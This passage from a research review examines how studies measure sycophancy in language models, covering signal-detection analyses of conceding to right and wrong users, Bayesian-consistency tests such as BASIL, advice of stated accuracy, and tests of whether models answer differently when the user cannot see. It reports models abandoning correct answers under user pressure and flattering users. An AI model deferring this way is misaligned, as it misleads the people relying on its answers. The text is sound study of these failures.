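| Ministral 3 3B | 90% / 74% | 0.62 | −0.95 | 86% / 74% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% / 99% | 0.11 | −2.30 | 98% / 96% | 0.27 | −1.85 |

Every kind of pressure produced more concessions than the neutral control, in every model and on both sets of questions. Only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well, with a d′ between about 1.5 and 1.8 under all four kinds of pressure. DeepSeek and the Ministral models had a d′ below 0.9 and conceded easily. Llama conceded so often that its values of d′ and c mean little, since *z* changes very steeply near 100%.

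Ranking the models by correction rate alone would have reversed this order. Under plain disagreement, Llama corrected 99% of its errors and GPT-6 Luna corrected only 46%, but Llama would have adopted almost any answer, right or wrong.

Repetition is the clearest case of a model becoming readier to concede without any change in how well it discriminates between right and wrong users. When users kept repeating their answer, GPT-6 Luna conceded to 83% of those who were right and 25% of those who were wrong. Compared with plain disagreement, c fell from 0.92 to −0.13, while d′ hardly changed (1.64 and 1.61). Repeating a claim adds almost no evidence, so the extra concessions were hard to justify whether or not the final answer was right. Yet most of them still count under the answer key as successes on the set where users are right and as failures on the set where they are wrong.

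Basta and colleagues excluded disagreement messages in which the user also stated an identity, such as being a government regulator, from their formal test of citations, though the table includes them. Citations made five of the seven models more ready to concede, with drops in c ranging from 0.23 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.93 for DeepSeek. Citations also lowered d′ in DeepSeek and all three Ministral models. Stronger wording had much less effect. It reliably made concessions more common only in Ministral 14B, and it made them rarer in the GPT-6 models.

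As noted earlier, this comparison is confounded because the cited books were real only when the user was right. The GPT-6 models may have done well by distinguishing real books, such as Hull's *Options, Futures and Other Derivatives*, from invented ones, rather than right answers from wrong ones. A cleaner experiment would also cite real books for wrong answers and invented books for right ones.

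#### An instruction to revise only on evidence

Basta and colleagues then tried a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. They instructed the model to re-check its answer when a user insisted or claimed expertise, to change the answer only for an argument or fact that held up when re-examined, and to ask for reasons when the user gave none. On GPT-6 Luna, Llama and Ministral 3B, they compared this prompt with the ordinary prompt and with a one-line warning not to simply agree with the user.

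When users claimed authority, Llama's rate of conceding to wrong users fell from 97% to 11%, but its rate of conceding to right users also fell, from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna's rate fell from 7% to 1% for wrong users and from 61% to 32% for right users. Ministral 3B's rate rose from 62% to 78% for wrong users and hardly changed for right users (88% and 87%). Discrimination between right and wrong users, measured by d′, improved reliably only in Llama, and part of that improvement came from moving away from a ceiling where d′ is hard to estimate. GPT-6 Luna's d′ fell by 0.37 under plain disagreement.

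Basta and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge such remedies by discrimination. That seems too strict, since a better threshold for conceding is also useful. GPT-6 Luna had 1,306 consistent right answers and 148 consistent wrong ones. If a user claiming authority challenged all of them, and the measured rates held, its accuracy would rise by about 0.2 points under the ordinary prompt and 2.6 under the new instruction. Llama, with 959 right and 404 wrong, would lose 39 points under the ordinary prompt and gain about 4 under the instruction. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that the instruction helped both models, even though it mostly made them more reluctant to concede. In a second study of customer-support agents, the stronger models' readiness to concede on answers did not predict their policy violations, so these figures should not replace a test of actions.

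### What the answer key leaves out

Good evidence sometimes supports a wrong answer, so some caving is warranted, as the earlier example of a source with 90% accuracy showed. The reverse problem is more common in these experiments: a user's bare assertion is weak evidence, but it can be true. DeepSeek corrected 79% of its errors when a user disagreed and named the right answer, whereas a request to double-check changed only 12%. The answer key gives these corrections full marks whatever caused them. Perhaps the named answer helped, since checking a proposed solution is often easier than finding one. Or DeepSeek may have just adopted the user's answer, as it did for 55% of the users who were wrong.

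#### Different questions behind the two rates

Caving rates are calculated from questions the model first answered correctly, and correction rates from questions it first got wrong, which are usually harder. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models moved toward a user's view more often when their answer without it had been wrong, which suggests they may have been less confident in those answers. A model might therefore concede more often to users who are right just because it was unsure, without assessing what they said.

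The counts that Çelebi and colleagues published show how large this effect could be, because every claim in their experiment was false. GPT-4 switched to the expert's wrong option on 74% of the questions it had first answered correctly. When its first answer was wrong and different from the expert's, it switched to the expert's option 93% of the time. Using 93% as *H* and 74% as *F* gives a d′ of 0.84, even though the expert was never right. For DeepSeek-Chat, *H* is 63%, *F* is 37%, and d′ is 0.66.

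These values are about as high as those of the weaker models in Basta and colleagues' experiment, so a d′ of that size doesn't prove that a model can recognise a correct challenge. The weaker models' values may still reflect this ability, since the models and prompts differ and Basta and colleagues had screened out questions on which models wavered. A better test would use only questions that the model first got wrong. For the same question and first answer, the user could push for the correct option in one conversation and a different wrong option in another, so that only the truth of the user's claim varies.

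The choice of baseline can also create an asymmetry. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four open models the answers of six simulated peers. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, up from 15.6% when the peers were split. When all six were correct, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, up from 32.7%. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the questions behind the second pair of figures are probably harder. But the correct answer was also the most common one in the split group, where three peers gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. Switching to six wrong peers therefore changed which answer had the most support, while switching to six correct peers only added support for the same answer. Qwen2.5-7B adopted the unanimous answer almost regardless of whether it was correct,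 fixing 98.2% of its errors and abandoning 95.5% of its right answers. Measured from the split group, however, the first rate rose by 43 points and the second by 91.

#### Questions without a key

Much of what people discuss with a model has no agreed answer. Zhao and colleagues also had models argue about contested claims, and found them easier to persuade on these than on exam questions. The results don't show whether this is a fault, because a model may reasonably hold a view on a contested matter less firmly than a fact, but it may also drop that view for no good reason. Safety questions have an answer key only because the people who built the benchmark decided which option was safe.

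Even factual answer keys can cause mistakes. In Basta and colleagues' experiment, a formatting difference made some correct answers look wrong, so the simulated user "corrected" the model to the answer it had already given. The researchers removed 1,078 such conversations, 5.1% of those in which the user was supposed to be right.

#### The case for using it anyway

The best defence of judging shifts by the answer key is that luck averages out over many questions, so warranted updating makes a model more accurate. Suppose a model answers 2,000 two-option questions. It is 95% confident in its answers to half of them and 55% confident in the rest, and it is well calibrated, so it gets 950 right in the first half and 550 in the second. A user who is right 70% of the time, independently of the model, then answers every question. The model should keep its own answers in the first half and adopt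 the user's in the second, by the standard in the section on how far a claim should move a belief.

The model will then correct 315 errors and abandon 165 right answers, raising its accuracy from 75% to 82.5%. Giving in was warranted in all 165 of those cases.

The same model concedes to 90% of users who correctly disagree with it and 37% of those who wrongly disagree. Its d′ is 1.62, about the same as the GPT-6 models', although it decides whether to concede using only its confidence in its own answer, without examining what the user says. This ability is valuable, but it is different from being able to detect a false claim.

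Accuracy is a fair test of updating only if the questions are a fair sample, and the benchmarks don't provide one. Researchers fix in advance how often the user is right (never in PARROT, about half the time in Basta and colleagues' balanced sets), and the model has no way to determine that rate. A loss of accuracy would count against a model's updating only if researchers drew the user's answers independently of the model's and kept the questions on which the two agree.

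## Judging shifts by the model's own probabilities

Another way to judge an update is to check whether the model's new credence follows from other credences it reports. This method doesn't need an answer key, which can't be used to grade a single update and usually doesn't exist for moral or political questions. Suppose a model gives two negotiators a 60% chance of reaching a deal, and estimates that a certain piece of news would be twice as likely before a deal as before a breakdown. By Bayes' rule, it should put the chance of a deal at 75% once it has the news. Any other figure is inconsistent with its earlier answers, whether or not the negotiators reach a deal.

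Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, built a test of sycophancy on this kind of consistency. For an outcome X and a piece of evidence E, they ask the model for five probabilities in separate prompts:

- the prior, P(X)
- the probability of the evidence, P(E)
- the likelihood of the evidence if X is true, P(E|X)
- the likelihood of the evidence if X is false, P(E|¬X)
- the posterior, P(X|E), which is the model's credence in X once it has the evidence

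They set the answer for P(E) aside and use the prior and the two likelihoods to compute the posterior that the model should have stated:

P\*(X|E) = P(E|X) P(X) / [P(E|X) P(X) + P(E|¬X) (1 − P(X))].

The model gives its posterior under three conditions. In the no-opinion condition, it is told to suppose that E happens. In the third-party condition, a named person believes that X will occur because E happens. In the user condition, "I" replaces the name.

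Take two people haggling over a used bicycle, where X is a sale and E is the seller mentioning a house move on Friday. Suppose the model gives a prior of 0.60 and likelihoods of 0.50 and 0.25. The computed posterior is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Here are some invented answers for the three conditions:

| Condition | Stated posterior | Log-odds | Distance from 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
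| A third party expects a sale | 0.78 | 1.27 | 0.03 |
| The user expects a sale | 0.88 | 1.99 | 0.13 |

BASIL has two measures. One is the shift in log-odds, which here is 0.42 when a third party's opinion is added and another 0.73 when the opinion is the user's instead. The other is the change in "Bayesian error", the root mean square distance between stated and computed posteriors over all cases. With a single case this is the distance itself, so the user's opinion raises the error by 0.08. The third party's opinion lowers it by 0.02, because the model had underweighted the evidence and the opinion happened to move its stated posterior closer to the computed one.

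### What BASIL found

Atwell and colleagues gave models 500 conversation snippets and 500 scenarios. The models predicted how each conversation would end and judged whether the action in each scenario was moral or socially acceptable. GPT-5.1 wrote the evidence for the conversations and the moral scenarios. For social acceptability, the evidence was the country where the action took place. The table gives results for models asked directly for a probability.

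| Model | Shift toward third party | Further shift toward user | Total shift | Change in Bayesian error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 | +0.059 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 | +0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 | −0.032 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 | +0.016 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 | −0.012 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 | +0.004 |

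Phi-4's average log-odds shifts for the two steps sum to 0.38, but its average total shift is 0.29. These figures would match if all the averages covered the same cases. They presumably cover slightly different cases, since a stated probability of 0 or 1 has no finite log-odds.

Every model shifted more when the user said "I believe" than when the same belief was attributed to a stranger, and all six differences were statistically significant. This gap is stronger evidence of sycophancy than the size of the total shifts, which could be reasonable responses to a fallible source. GPT-4o-mini's shift of 0.40 multiplies the odds by about 1.5, which would be right for a source that is correct 60% of the time on a two-way question. The same calculation gives 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76% for Llama 3.2 1B.

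Overall, the user's opinion significantly raised Bayesian error only in the two Llama models. Atwell and colleagues then separated cases in which the model had updated past the computed posterior before it was given any opinion from cases in which it had updated too little. When the user's opinion raised GPT-4o-mini's credence, the model's error rose by 0.097 if it had already updated too far and fell by 0.104 if it had updated too little. Atwell and colleagues call the improvement a "compensatory distortion" because deference offsets a model's tendency to update too little on the evidence.

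Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic. A credence that is too high moves further from the target when it rises, while one that is too low moves closer unless it overshoots by more than the original gap. Chance also contributes, because a credence that was low partly by chance will tend to be higher the next time the model states it. Still, removing a model's deference could make its credences less coherent if the model also underrates evidence, so a researcher needs to check for both.

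### An opinion that counts for nothing

BASIL's computed posterior takes account of the evidence E but not of the opinion. In the user condition, the model has received both. If O is the user's statement that X will happen, the correct odds are

odds of X before × P(E|X)/P(E|¬X) × P(O|X,E)/P(O|¬X,E).

The error measure leaves out the last ratio, in effect setting it to 1, so any movement toward the user beyond 0.75 in the bicycle example counts as error. But suppose users who predict the outcome of such negotiations are right 70% of the time, even among cases with the same evidence. The last ratio is then 7/3, which raises the odds from 3 to 1 to 7 to 1. The correct posterior is therefore 0.875, and the answer of 0.88, the worst of the three by BASIL's measure, would be almost exactly right.

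The ratio could arguably be set at 1, because the user's stated reason for expecting a sale is the house move, which the prompt already contains. The opinion then adds only another person's reading of the same fact, and Elga and Kelly disagree about how much that should count. But a real user may know more than they say, for example because they attended the negotiation they are asking about.

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, also give the user's view no weight, but they choose claims and prompts that justify doing so. They use 349 claims about which an ordinary user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, and they discard prompts that contain new evidence. Other models then judge how strongly each prompt and each reply supports the claim. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds on the user's, so a score of 20 means that the replies' log-odds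 shift about a fifth as much as the users' do. On conversational prompts, current flagship models ranged from roughly zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. Since the screening leaves the user's opinion with almost no value as evidence, a score of 28 is hard to defend as warranted updating. The exact figure is less certain, because two models wrote the prompts and every model tested scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's conversational prompts than on the other's.

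BASIL's third-party condition partly fixes this problem. If a stranger's opinion and the user's are equally good evidence, the extra shift toward the user is unjustified, however strong that evidence is. The log-odds comparison is therefore more trustworthy than the error measure, which compares both conditions with the same opinion-free posterior. But it can't show whether the shift toward the stranger was the right size, and about four-fifths of GPT-4o-mini's total shift had already occurred in the third-party condition. Atwell and colleagues also expect some sycophancy in that condition, because a user who quotes only one side may seem to favour it. Subtracting the third-party shift would then remove some of the sycophancy they want to measure.

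Another flaw in the prompts is that only the no-opinion prompt tells the model to take E as known. The other two present E as someone's reason for their belief, so the model may doubt it. Adding an opinion therefore also weakens the evidence, which may be why the small Llama models moved slightly away from the third party's view. The comparison between the third-party and user prompts doesn't have this flaw, since they differ only in whose belief they report.

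### Training a model to be consistent

Atwell and colleagues also used Bayesian error to train Llama 3.2 1B with two methods, neither of which requires an answer key. In BayesSFT, they selected the 600 cases in which the model's stated posterior was most consistent when no opinion was given, and fine-tuned the model to give those posteriors under all three conditions. In BayesDPO, they showed the model pairs of candidate posteriors and rewarded the one nearer to the computed value.

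| Llama 3.2 1B | Toward third party | Further toward user | Total | Total, five samples per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.51 |
| BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.34 |

Both methods significantly reduced Bayesian error in every condition, but their effect on deference was more mixed. BayesSFT almost removed the special weight the model gave to users, largely because the model also began moving toward third parties. With five samples per question, BayesSFT increased the total shift, while BayesDPO reduced it under both ways of asking. An appendix lists BayesSFT's total as 0.03 instead of 0.78, so that figure needs checking. Atwell and colleagues also don't describe a separate set of test cases.

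The training target also ignores the opinion, so a model that learned it perfectly would never shift in response to anyone's opinion, however well informed. A fairer target would include opinions from sources of known reliability and reward the model for shifting by the right amount.

Atwell and colleagues also tried a correction that requires no training. They adjusted the priors to match known outcomes, shifted each stated posterior by the same amount in log-odds as its prior, and recomputed the Bayesian posterior from the adjusted prior. This reduced Bayesian error. But recomputing shifts the Bayesian posterior by that same amount, so the log-odds gap between the stated and Bayesian posteriors doesn't change, except where a probability was 0 or 1. The error can still fall because the same log-odds gap is a smaller difference in probability at some points on the scale than at others. The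 correction therefore doesn't make the model's updating more consistent, though it may make its credences more accurate.

### Advice of stated accuracy

A researcher can supply the missing ratio by telling the model how reliable the source is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. A second prompt gave the answer of a fictitious second language model, along with its stated accuracy (50, 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100%). This answer agreed with the model's first answer, opposed it, or was replaced with "xx" to give no advice. The second prompt also either showed the model its first answer or replaced that with "xx".

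The researchers measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the two answer letters, rescaled to match its accuracy. They compared its final confidence with that of an ideal observer, who starts from the model's initial confidence and applies Bayes' rule to advice of the stated accuracy. Unlike BASIL's reference, this one gives the advice its full weight.

Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B, the main model, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. With the answer visible, every change followed opposing advice. With the answer hidden and no advice, the model still gave a different answer about 12% of the time (inferred from the averages). That is the amount of change to expect from random sampling and small differences in wording.

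Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21, even without advice. The answer came from the same model with the same knowledge, so seeing it again should have had almost no effect. Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations. Gemma wasn't just copying, because on a trivial task it changed 74.5% of visible answers when the researchers had swapped in wrong ones, compared with 8.8% when they hadn't. When the visible answer was described as another model's, the effect disappeared, with Gemma changing 33.2% of answers when they were visible and 31.3% when they were hidden. The researchers conclude that the model favours an answer because it is its own.

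The other main finding was that models gave opposing advice too much weight. The last two columns below show the observed change in confidence divided by the ideal change, measured with the first answer hidden. A ratio of 1 would be correct.

| Model | Changed after opposing advice, answer hidden | Changed after opposing advice, answer visible | Ratio for opposing advice | Ratio for agreeing advice |
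|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – | – |

OpenAI doesn't release the answer probabilities for o1-preview, so it has no ratios. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, could not follow the advice.

The ratios of actual to ideal change probably exaggerate the difference between the model's responses to opposing and agreeing advice, because confidence has more room to fall than to rise. If a model starts at 0.90 and an 80% accurate adviser agrees, the ideal confidence is 0.973, and even a jump to complete certainty would give a ratio of only 1.4. If the adviser disagrees, the ideal is 0.69, and a fall to zero would give a ratio of 4.3. Ratios also become very large when the ideal change is close to zero. Comparing changes in log-odds would fix the first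 problem, because log-odds have no upper or lower limit.

Still, Gemma 3 12B clearly overreacted to opposing advice. When its first answer was hidden, such advice left it 0.30 less confident than the ideal observer. It also switched answers too readily. It should have followed an opposing adviser only when the adviser's accuracy exceeded its own confidence, but it switched more than half the time whenever its confidence was below about 0.77 for a 50% adviser, 0.92 for a 60% adviser and 0.96 for a 70% adviser. It followed the 50% adviser this often even though the prompt included the fact that 50% was chance level.

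In an ordinary chat, the model can see its first answer, and the two biases partly cancel. When advice opposed the visible answer, Gemma 3 12B's confidence was only 0.09 above the ideal, and Gemma 3 27B's was within 0.01 of it. A researcher who ran only the version with visible answers might have concluded that Gemma 3 27B weighs advice almost perfectly. GPT-4o's biases did not cancel, and its confidence was 0.25 below the ideal.

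Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy can't fully explain these results, since a sycophantic model should overrate agreement as well as disagreement. The advice also came from another model, not the user, so the experiment measures how models weigh advice in general. None of the five models is current, so the specific ratios shouldn't be used to predict how a 2026 model would behave.

### Consistency over many updates

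A single incoherent update may be an accident, so some researchers look for consistency across thousands. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which is the correlation between

log [P(E|A) / P(E|B)] and log-odds of A over B after E − log-odds of A over B before E.

The left-hand quantity is the update implied by the model's own likelihoods, and the right-hand quantity is the update the model actually makes. In one example, A is the statement that the speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen, B is the statement that it is William Shakespeare, and E is a preference for "social observers". The researchers took every probability from the model's next-word predictions, so they didn't have to ask the model to state any probabilities.

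Over 6,460 such comparisons, the coefficient ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters, rising steadily with the logarithm of model size. But the coefficient is a correlation, so it doesn't measure how large the updates are. A model that always moved a tenth of the required distance would still score 1. The slope of actual on required updates was between 0.30 and 0.48, which means the models moved less than half as far as their own likelihoods required.

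Kumaran and colleagues found the opposite with opposing advice. The tasks differ greatly, however, and Imran and colleagues tested only models without chat training. Random error in the required updates would also flatten the slope. Imran and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but they note that the slope was lower when the evidence was a phrase to which the model assigned low probability.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the coefficient to agents that infer an opponent's type from its moves. It takes the likelihoods from the opponent's actual move probabilities, not from the agent's guesses about them, so the test covers both whether the agent understands its evidence and whether it is consistent.

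*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) presents a measure that doesn't use likelihoods. A model shouldn't expect its credence to move one way rather than the other, so across many questions its starting credence shouldn't predict the direction of the change. The score is the slope from regressing the change on the starting credence. A positive slope means that the model tends to become surer of whatever it already leaned toward. The paper reports that this was widespread when models reasoned about forecasts, contested opinions and paper reviews, and that higher scores went with less accurate forecasts.

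A model can get a positive score without updating badly. If it gives 0.6 to claims that are true 90% of the time, genuine evidence will usually raise its credence, however well it reasons. Random error in the starting credence pushes the score the other way and can hide a real bias. The rule also fails in a benchmark designed so that the user always disputes the model's answer, because even a perfect Bayesian would lose confidence every time.

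### Coherent but wrong

A model's probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be badly wrong. If a model assigns near-certainty to the false claim that the Danube is 1,900 km long, and also to the claim that reference works all copy the same error, it can disregard every atlas that gives a different length without breaking any rule of probability.

This limits how far anyone can repair BASIL. A researcher could add the missing ratio by asking the model how often users are right. But a model that said 99% would be coherent in adopting almost any user's answer, and the test would count it as a rational updater because its own estimate would set the standard. Leaving the user's opinion out of the calculation avoids this but treats every opinion as worthless. Stating the source's accuracy, as Kumaran and colleagues did, avoids both problems, but real conversations rarely include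 that information. Shapira and colleagues accordingly treat Bayes' rule as a standard for judging updates rather than a description of how models make them.

The elicited numbers are also unreliable. In the bicycle example, the prior and likelihoods imply that P(E) is 0.40. If the model had answered 0.60 when asked for P(E) directly, dividing by that figure would have given a posterior of 0.50 instead of 0.75, and the method provides no way to decide which answer to use. The problem is worse when likelihoods are small, as when the evidence is a country, because the difference between answers of 1% and 2% changes the odds by a factor of two. In BASIL, 6.3% of the computed posteriors were undefined and another 16.7% were exactly 0 or 1.

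Even with no opinion in the prompt, the six models' Bayesian error ranged from 0.20 to 0.45. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.29 if the computed posteriors were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The user's opinion caused small changes by comparison, none larger than 0.06 overall. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore checks whether a model's probabilities are coherent before comparing its updates with Bayes' rule. *Latent Coherence* (2026) offers a way to separate noise from real inconsistency. It asks each question in three wordings and subtracts the variation that wording alone produces, so a noisy but coherent model scores about zero.

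The way a researcher asks for a probability can reverse the direction of the measured shift. Llama 3.2 1B moved 1.16 toward the user when asked for a probability and 0.51 when asked five times, but it moved 0.80 away from the user when asked how many times out of ten it would say yes. Some of BASIL's prompts are also ambiguous. The social acceptability prompt specifies a decimal between 0 and 1 and then a number between 0 and 100, so an answer of 1 could mean certainty or one per cent. In financial forecasting, *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that extra information in the prompt could make probabilities less coherent, and that averaging repeated answers helped only modestly.

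Stated probabilities may not measure the same thing as the answer probabilities that Kumaran and colleagues used. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then later decide whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning first, stated confidence predicted this decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Rescaled answer probabilities predicted both about equally well, and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. This fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that stated probabilities predict a strong model's other choices. It complicates BASIL's results, because a user's agreement might make a model more willing to commit to an answer without changing its answer probability.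 Recording both measures before and after the user gives an opinion would show whether the two change together.

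## Judging shifts by changing who makes the claim

Atwell and colleagues' third-party condition suggests a separate rule for judging shifts without knowing how much an opinion is worth as evidence. A researcher attributes the same claim to the user and to someone else, and counts any extra shift toward the claim when it comes from the user as deference. If the user and the other person are equally likely to be right, "I think the Danube is 1,900 km long" should move a model no further than "Someone I asked thinks the Danube is 1,900 km long."

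The "Attribution Bias" test in the Syco-Bench benchmark follows the same rule. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes it as measuring how much a model favours a user's idea over someone else's.

### Two reasons to go along with others

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two ways a group can change what a person says. Under informational influence, people treat the views of others as evidence about what is true. Under normative influence, they go along with others to gain acceptance or avoid conflict. Either influence can produce the same answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people agreed with a majority that was plainly wrong about the lengths of lines, and we can't tell from their answers alone whether they doubted what they saw or disliked standing out.

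Asking for answers in private helps to separate a real change of mind from a wish for acceptance, because someone who only wants acceptance has less reason to repeat the new answer in private than someone who believes it. Changing who makes the claim separates them less well, since a model could give a user's claim extra weight either to please the user or because it overestimates what users know.

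Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested six models for normative influence with a question that had no correct answer. They told each model that it was in a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple, that it privately preferred one fruit, and that several other people preferred the other. They then varied the social setting and counted how often the model voted with these people, over 120 replies per condition.

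Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was named and visible to everyone than when it was anonymous. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the named ballot, but it conformed much more once the prompt added that the vote would affect later evaluations. Four models also conformed more when the prompt said that the same people would keep working together. Llama 3.1 8B didn't react to any of these changes. It also didn't react to a statement meant to exert informational influence, which said that the others had seen the room and knew its lighting and wall colour.

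The others' opinions were the same under both kinds of ballot, so the named ballot gave the models no better information about the fruit. But the models' only preference came from the prompt, and they may have taken the mention of a public vote as a cue to act like a person under social pressure. Voting with colleagues about a fruit bowl also isn't a mistake. The experiment therefore shows that an audience can affect a model's choices, but it doesn't show that a model will state a falsehood to please an audience.

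### The same wrong answer from different sources

Shapira and colleagues ran the comparison on factual questions with two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, and two Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make the error plausible, they used the wrong option that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated most likely. The sentence attributed the answer to the user ("I believe the answer is"), an unnamed other person, an expert, a reference work, several independent sources that agreed, or a lookup tool. The prompts asked only for the letter of an option.

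All of these sources led models to adopt wrong answers. Models followed experts, reference works and other apparently credible sources much more often than they followed the user, and they followed the user somewhat more often than the unnamed other person. By the rule of equal treatment, only the difference between the user and the unnamed person counts as deference to the user.

The tool results were among the most influential. The model called a tool named "lookup_answer", which returned the wrong option. Most models adopted that option nearly as often when the user only reported that the tool had returned it. Models therefore seem to respond mainly to an answer being presented as a lookup result, and much less to whether it comes from the tool or the user, even though a user can misreport a result.

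In a second experiment, models followed an independent source more often when its stated accuracy was higher (20, 50 or 90%). That is the right direction, but whether they moved by the right amount depends on their initial confidence. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a source that is right 20% of the time does better than random guessing. If its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong options, it is 2.25 times as likely to name a given option when that option is correct as when it is wrong. For the 90% source, the ratio is 81.

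If a model spreads its doubt evenly over the options it didn't choose, it should switch to the source's answer only if the source's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. If all its doubt falls on the option the source names, it should switch when its confidence is below 69% for the 20% source and below about 99% for the 90% source. A model that followed the 90% source to a false answer may therefore have updated correctly. Shapira and colleagues don't calculate this, and a rising adoption rate alone can't show whether the switches were warranted.

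The researchers also set the user against another source. A typical prompt attributed one wrong answer to a university professor and then a different wrong answer to the user. A second version swapped the two answers, so that neither source would benefit overall if one answer was more tempting. When models switched to one of these answers, they chose the more credible source's answer more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. If models were simply agreeing with the user, they should have chosen the user's answer more often.

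#### Experts who are also users

An earlier experiment seems to conflict with this sensitivity to credibility. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), a bare opinion from the user led models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average. Describing the user's expertise as beginner, intermediate or advanced changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model.

The two studies used different models, which may be the whole explanation. But models may also give weight to the expertise of people a user quotes and not to expertise the user claims. That would be hard to justify, because anyone can make either claim, and in most of the prompts written by Shapira and colleagues the expert's opinion reached the model only through the user's message. A direct test would compare "I teach this subject, and I think the answer is C" with "A professor who teaches this subject thinks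 the answer is C."

#### Claims with no speaker

Subtracting the effect of a third party's claim also assumes that the third party is a suitable baseline. In Hu and Qu's experiment, six lines asserting an answer with no speaker changed 66.5% of right answers. Labeling the same assertions "Person" lowered the rate to 57.4%, and presenting them as the verdicts of an expert panel raised it to 79.4%. The panel therefore adds about 13 points compared with the version with no speaker, but 22 points compared with the "Person" version.

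The labels had similar effects when the asserted answer was correct. Models then fixed 63.1% of their errors when no speaker was named, 55.5% when the claim came from ordinary people and 78.4% when it came from experts. This is reasonable, because a model that doesn't know whether a claim is true has to give an expert's claim extra weight whether the claim is right or wrong.

The small open models in this study were worse at accounting for whether sources were independent. Repeating one line could shift their answers more than having additional named people assert the same answer. These models were therefore responding more to the number of mentions than to the number of independent sources, although the arithmetic of copied reports showed that independent agreement should count for much more than repetition.

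### Deference as ordinary updating

Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is mostly a failure of what they call in-context updating, the useful practice of revising an answer in light of information in the prompt. On this view, a model that gives in to a user is revising its answer as it would after reading a textbook, but it gives too much weight to an unsupported claim, and it need not be seeking the user's approval.

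They support this by comparing how often models adopt an answer from the user and from a source described as trustworthy. Half of the suggestions were correct, on questions the model had first got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Both rates also fell together when the researchers used prompts meant to reduce sycophancy or, in open models, removed the weights that supported it.

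The researchers acknowledge that differences in confidence could produce the pattern across models, since a model that was very sure of its answers would resist every source. Opus 5 gives in to users less than Sonnet 5 does, but Sonnet 5 distinguishes more sharply between an unsupported user and a credible source, with a gap of 20 points compared with 6 for Opus 5. We can't tell from either the gap or the rate of agreement with users which model would end up with more true answers.

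Equal treatment can also hide an overreaction. Shapira and colleagues took baseline measurements of Llama 3.1 8B on questions with four or five options. An unsupported wrong suggestion shifted the model's log-odds toward the suggested answer by 5.59 when it came from the user and by 6.49 when it came from a source described as reliable. The user's suggestion had the smaller effect, so there is no sign of favouritism in the comparison. But even a source that is right 90% of the time warrants a shift of only 3.3 to 3.6 on such questions. To justify a shift of 5.59, the user would have to be right about 99% of the time.

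The raw answer probabilities of small models are often too extreme, so the 99% shouldn't be taken literally. Still, Llama's main fault here is that it accepts claims from almost any source. A test that only subtracts one source's effect from another's would not detect this.

### When the user cannot see the answer

The user both makes claims and reads the model's answers. A model might give the user a more agreeable answer without changing its original view. If so, its answer should change when the user isn't reading it.

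Shapira and colleagues tested this with the same factual questions. In one condition, the prompt told the model that the user would see its answer and might respond. In the other, it said that only an independent grader would see the answer and that the user could never find it out. Both prompts stated that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief pulled models toward the wrong answer by a similar amount in the two conditions.

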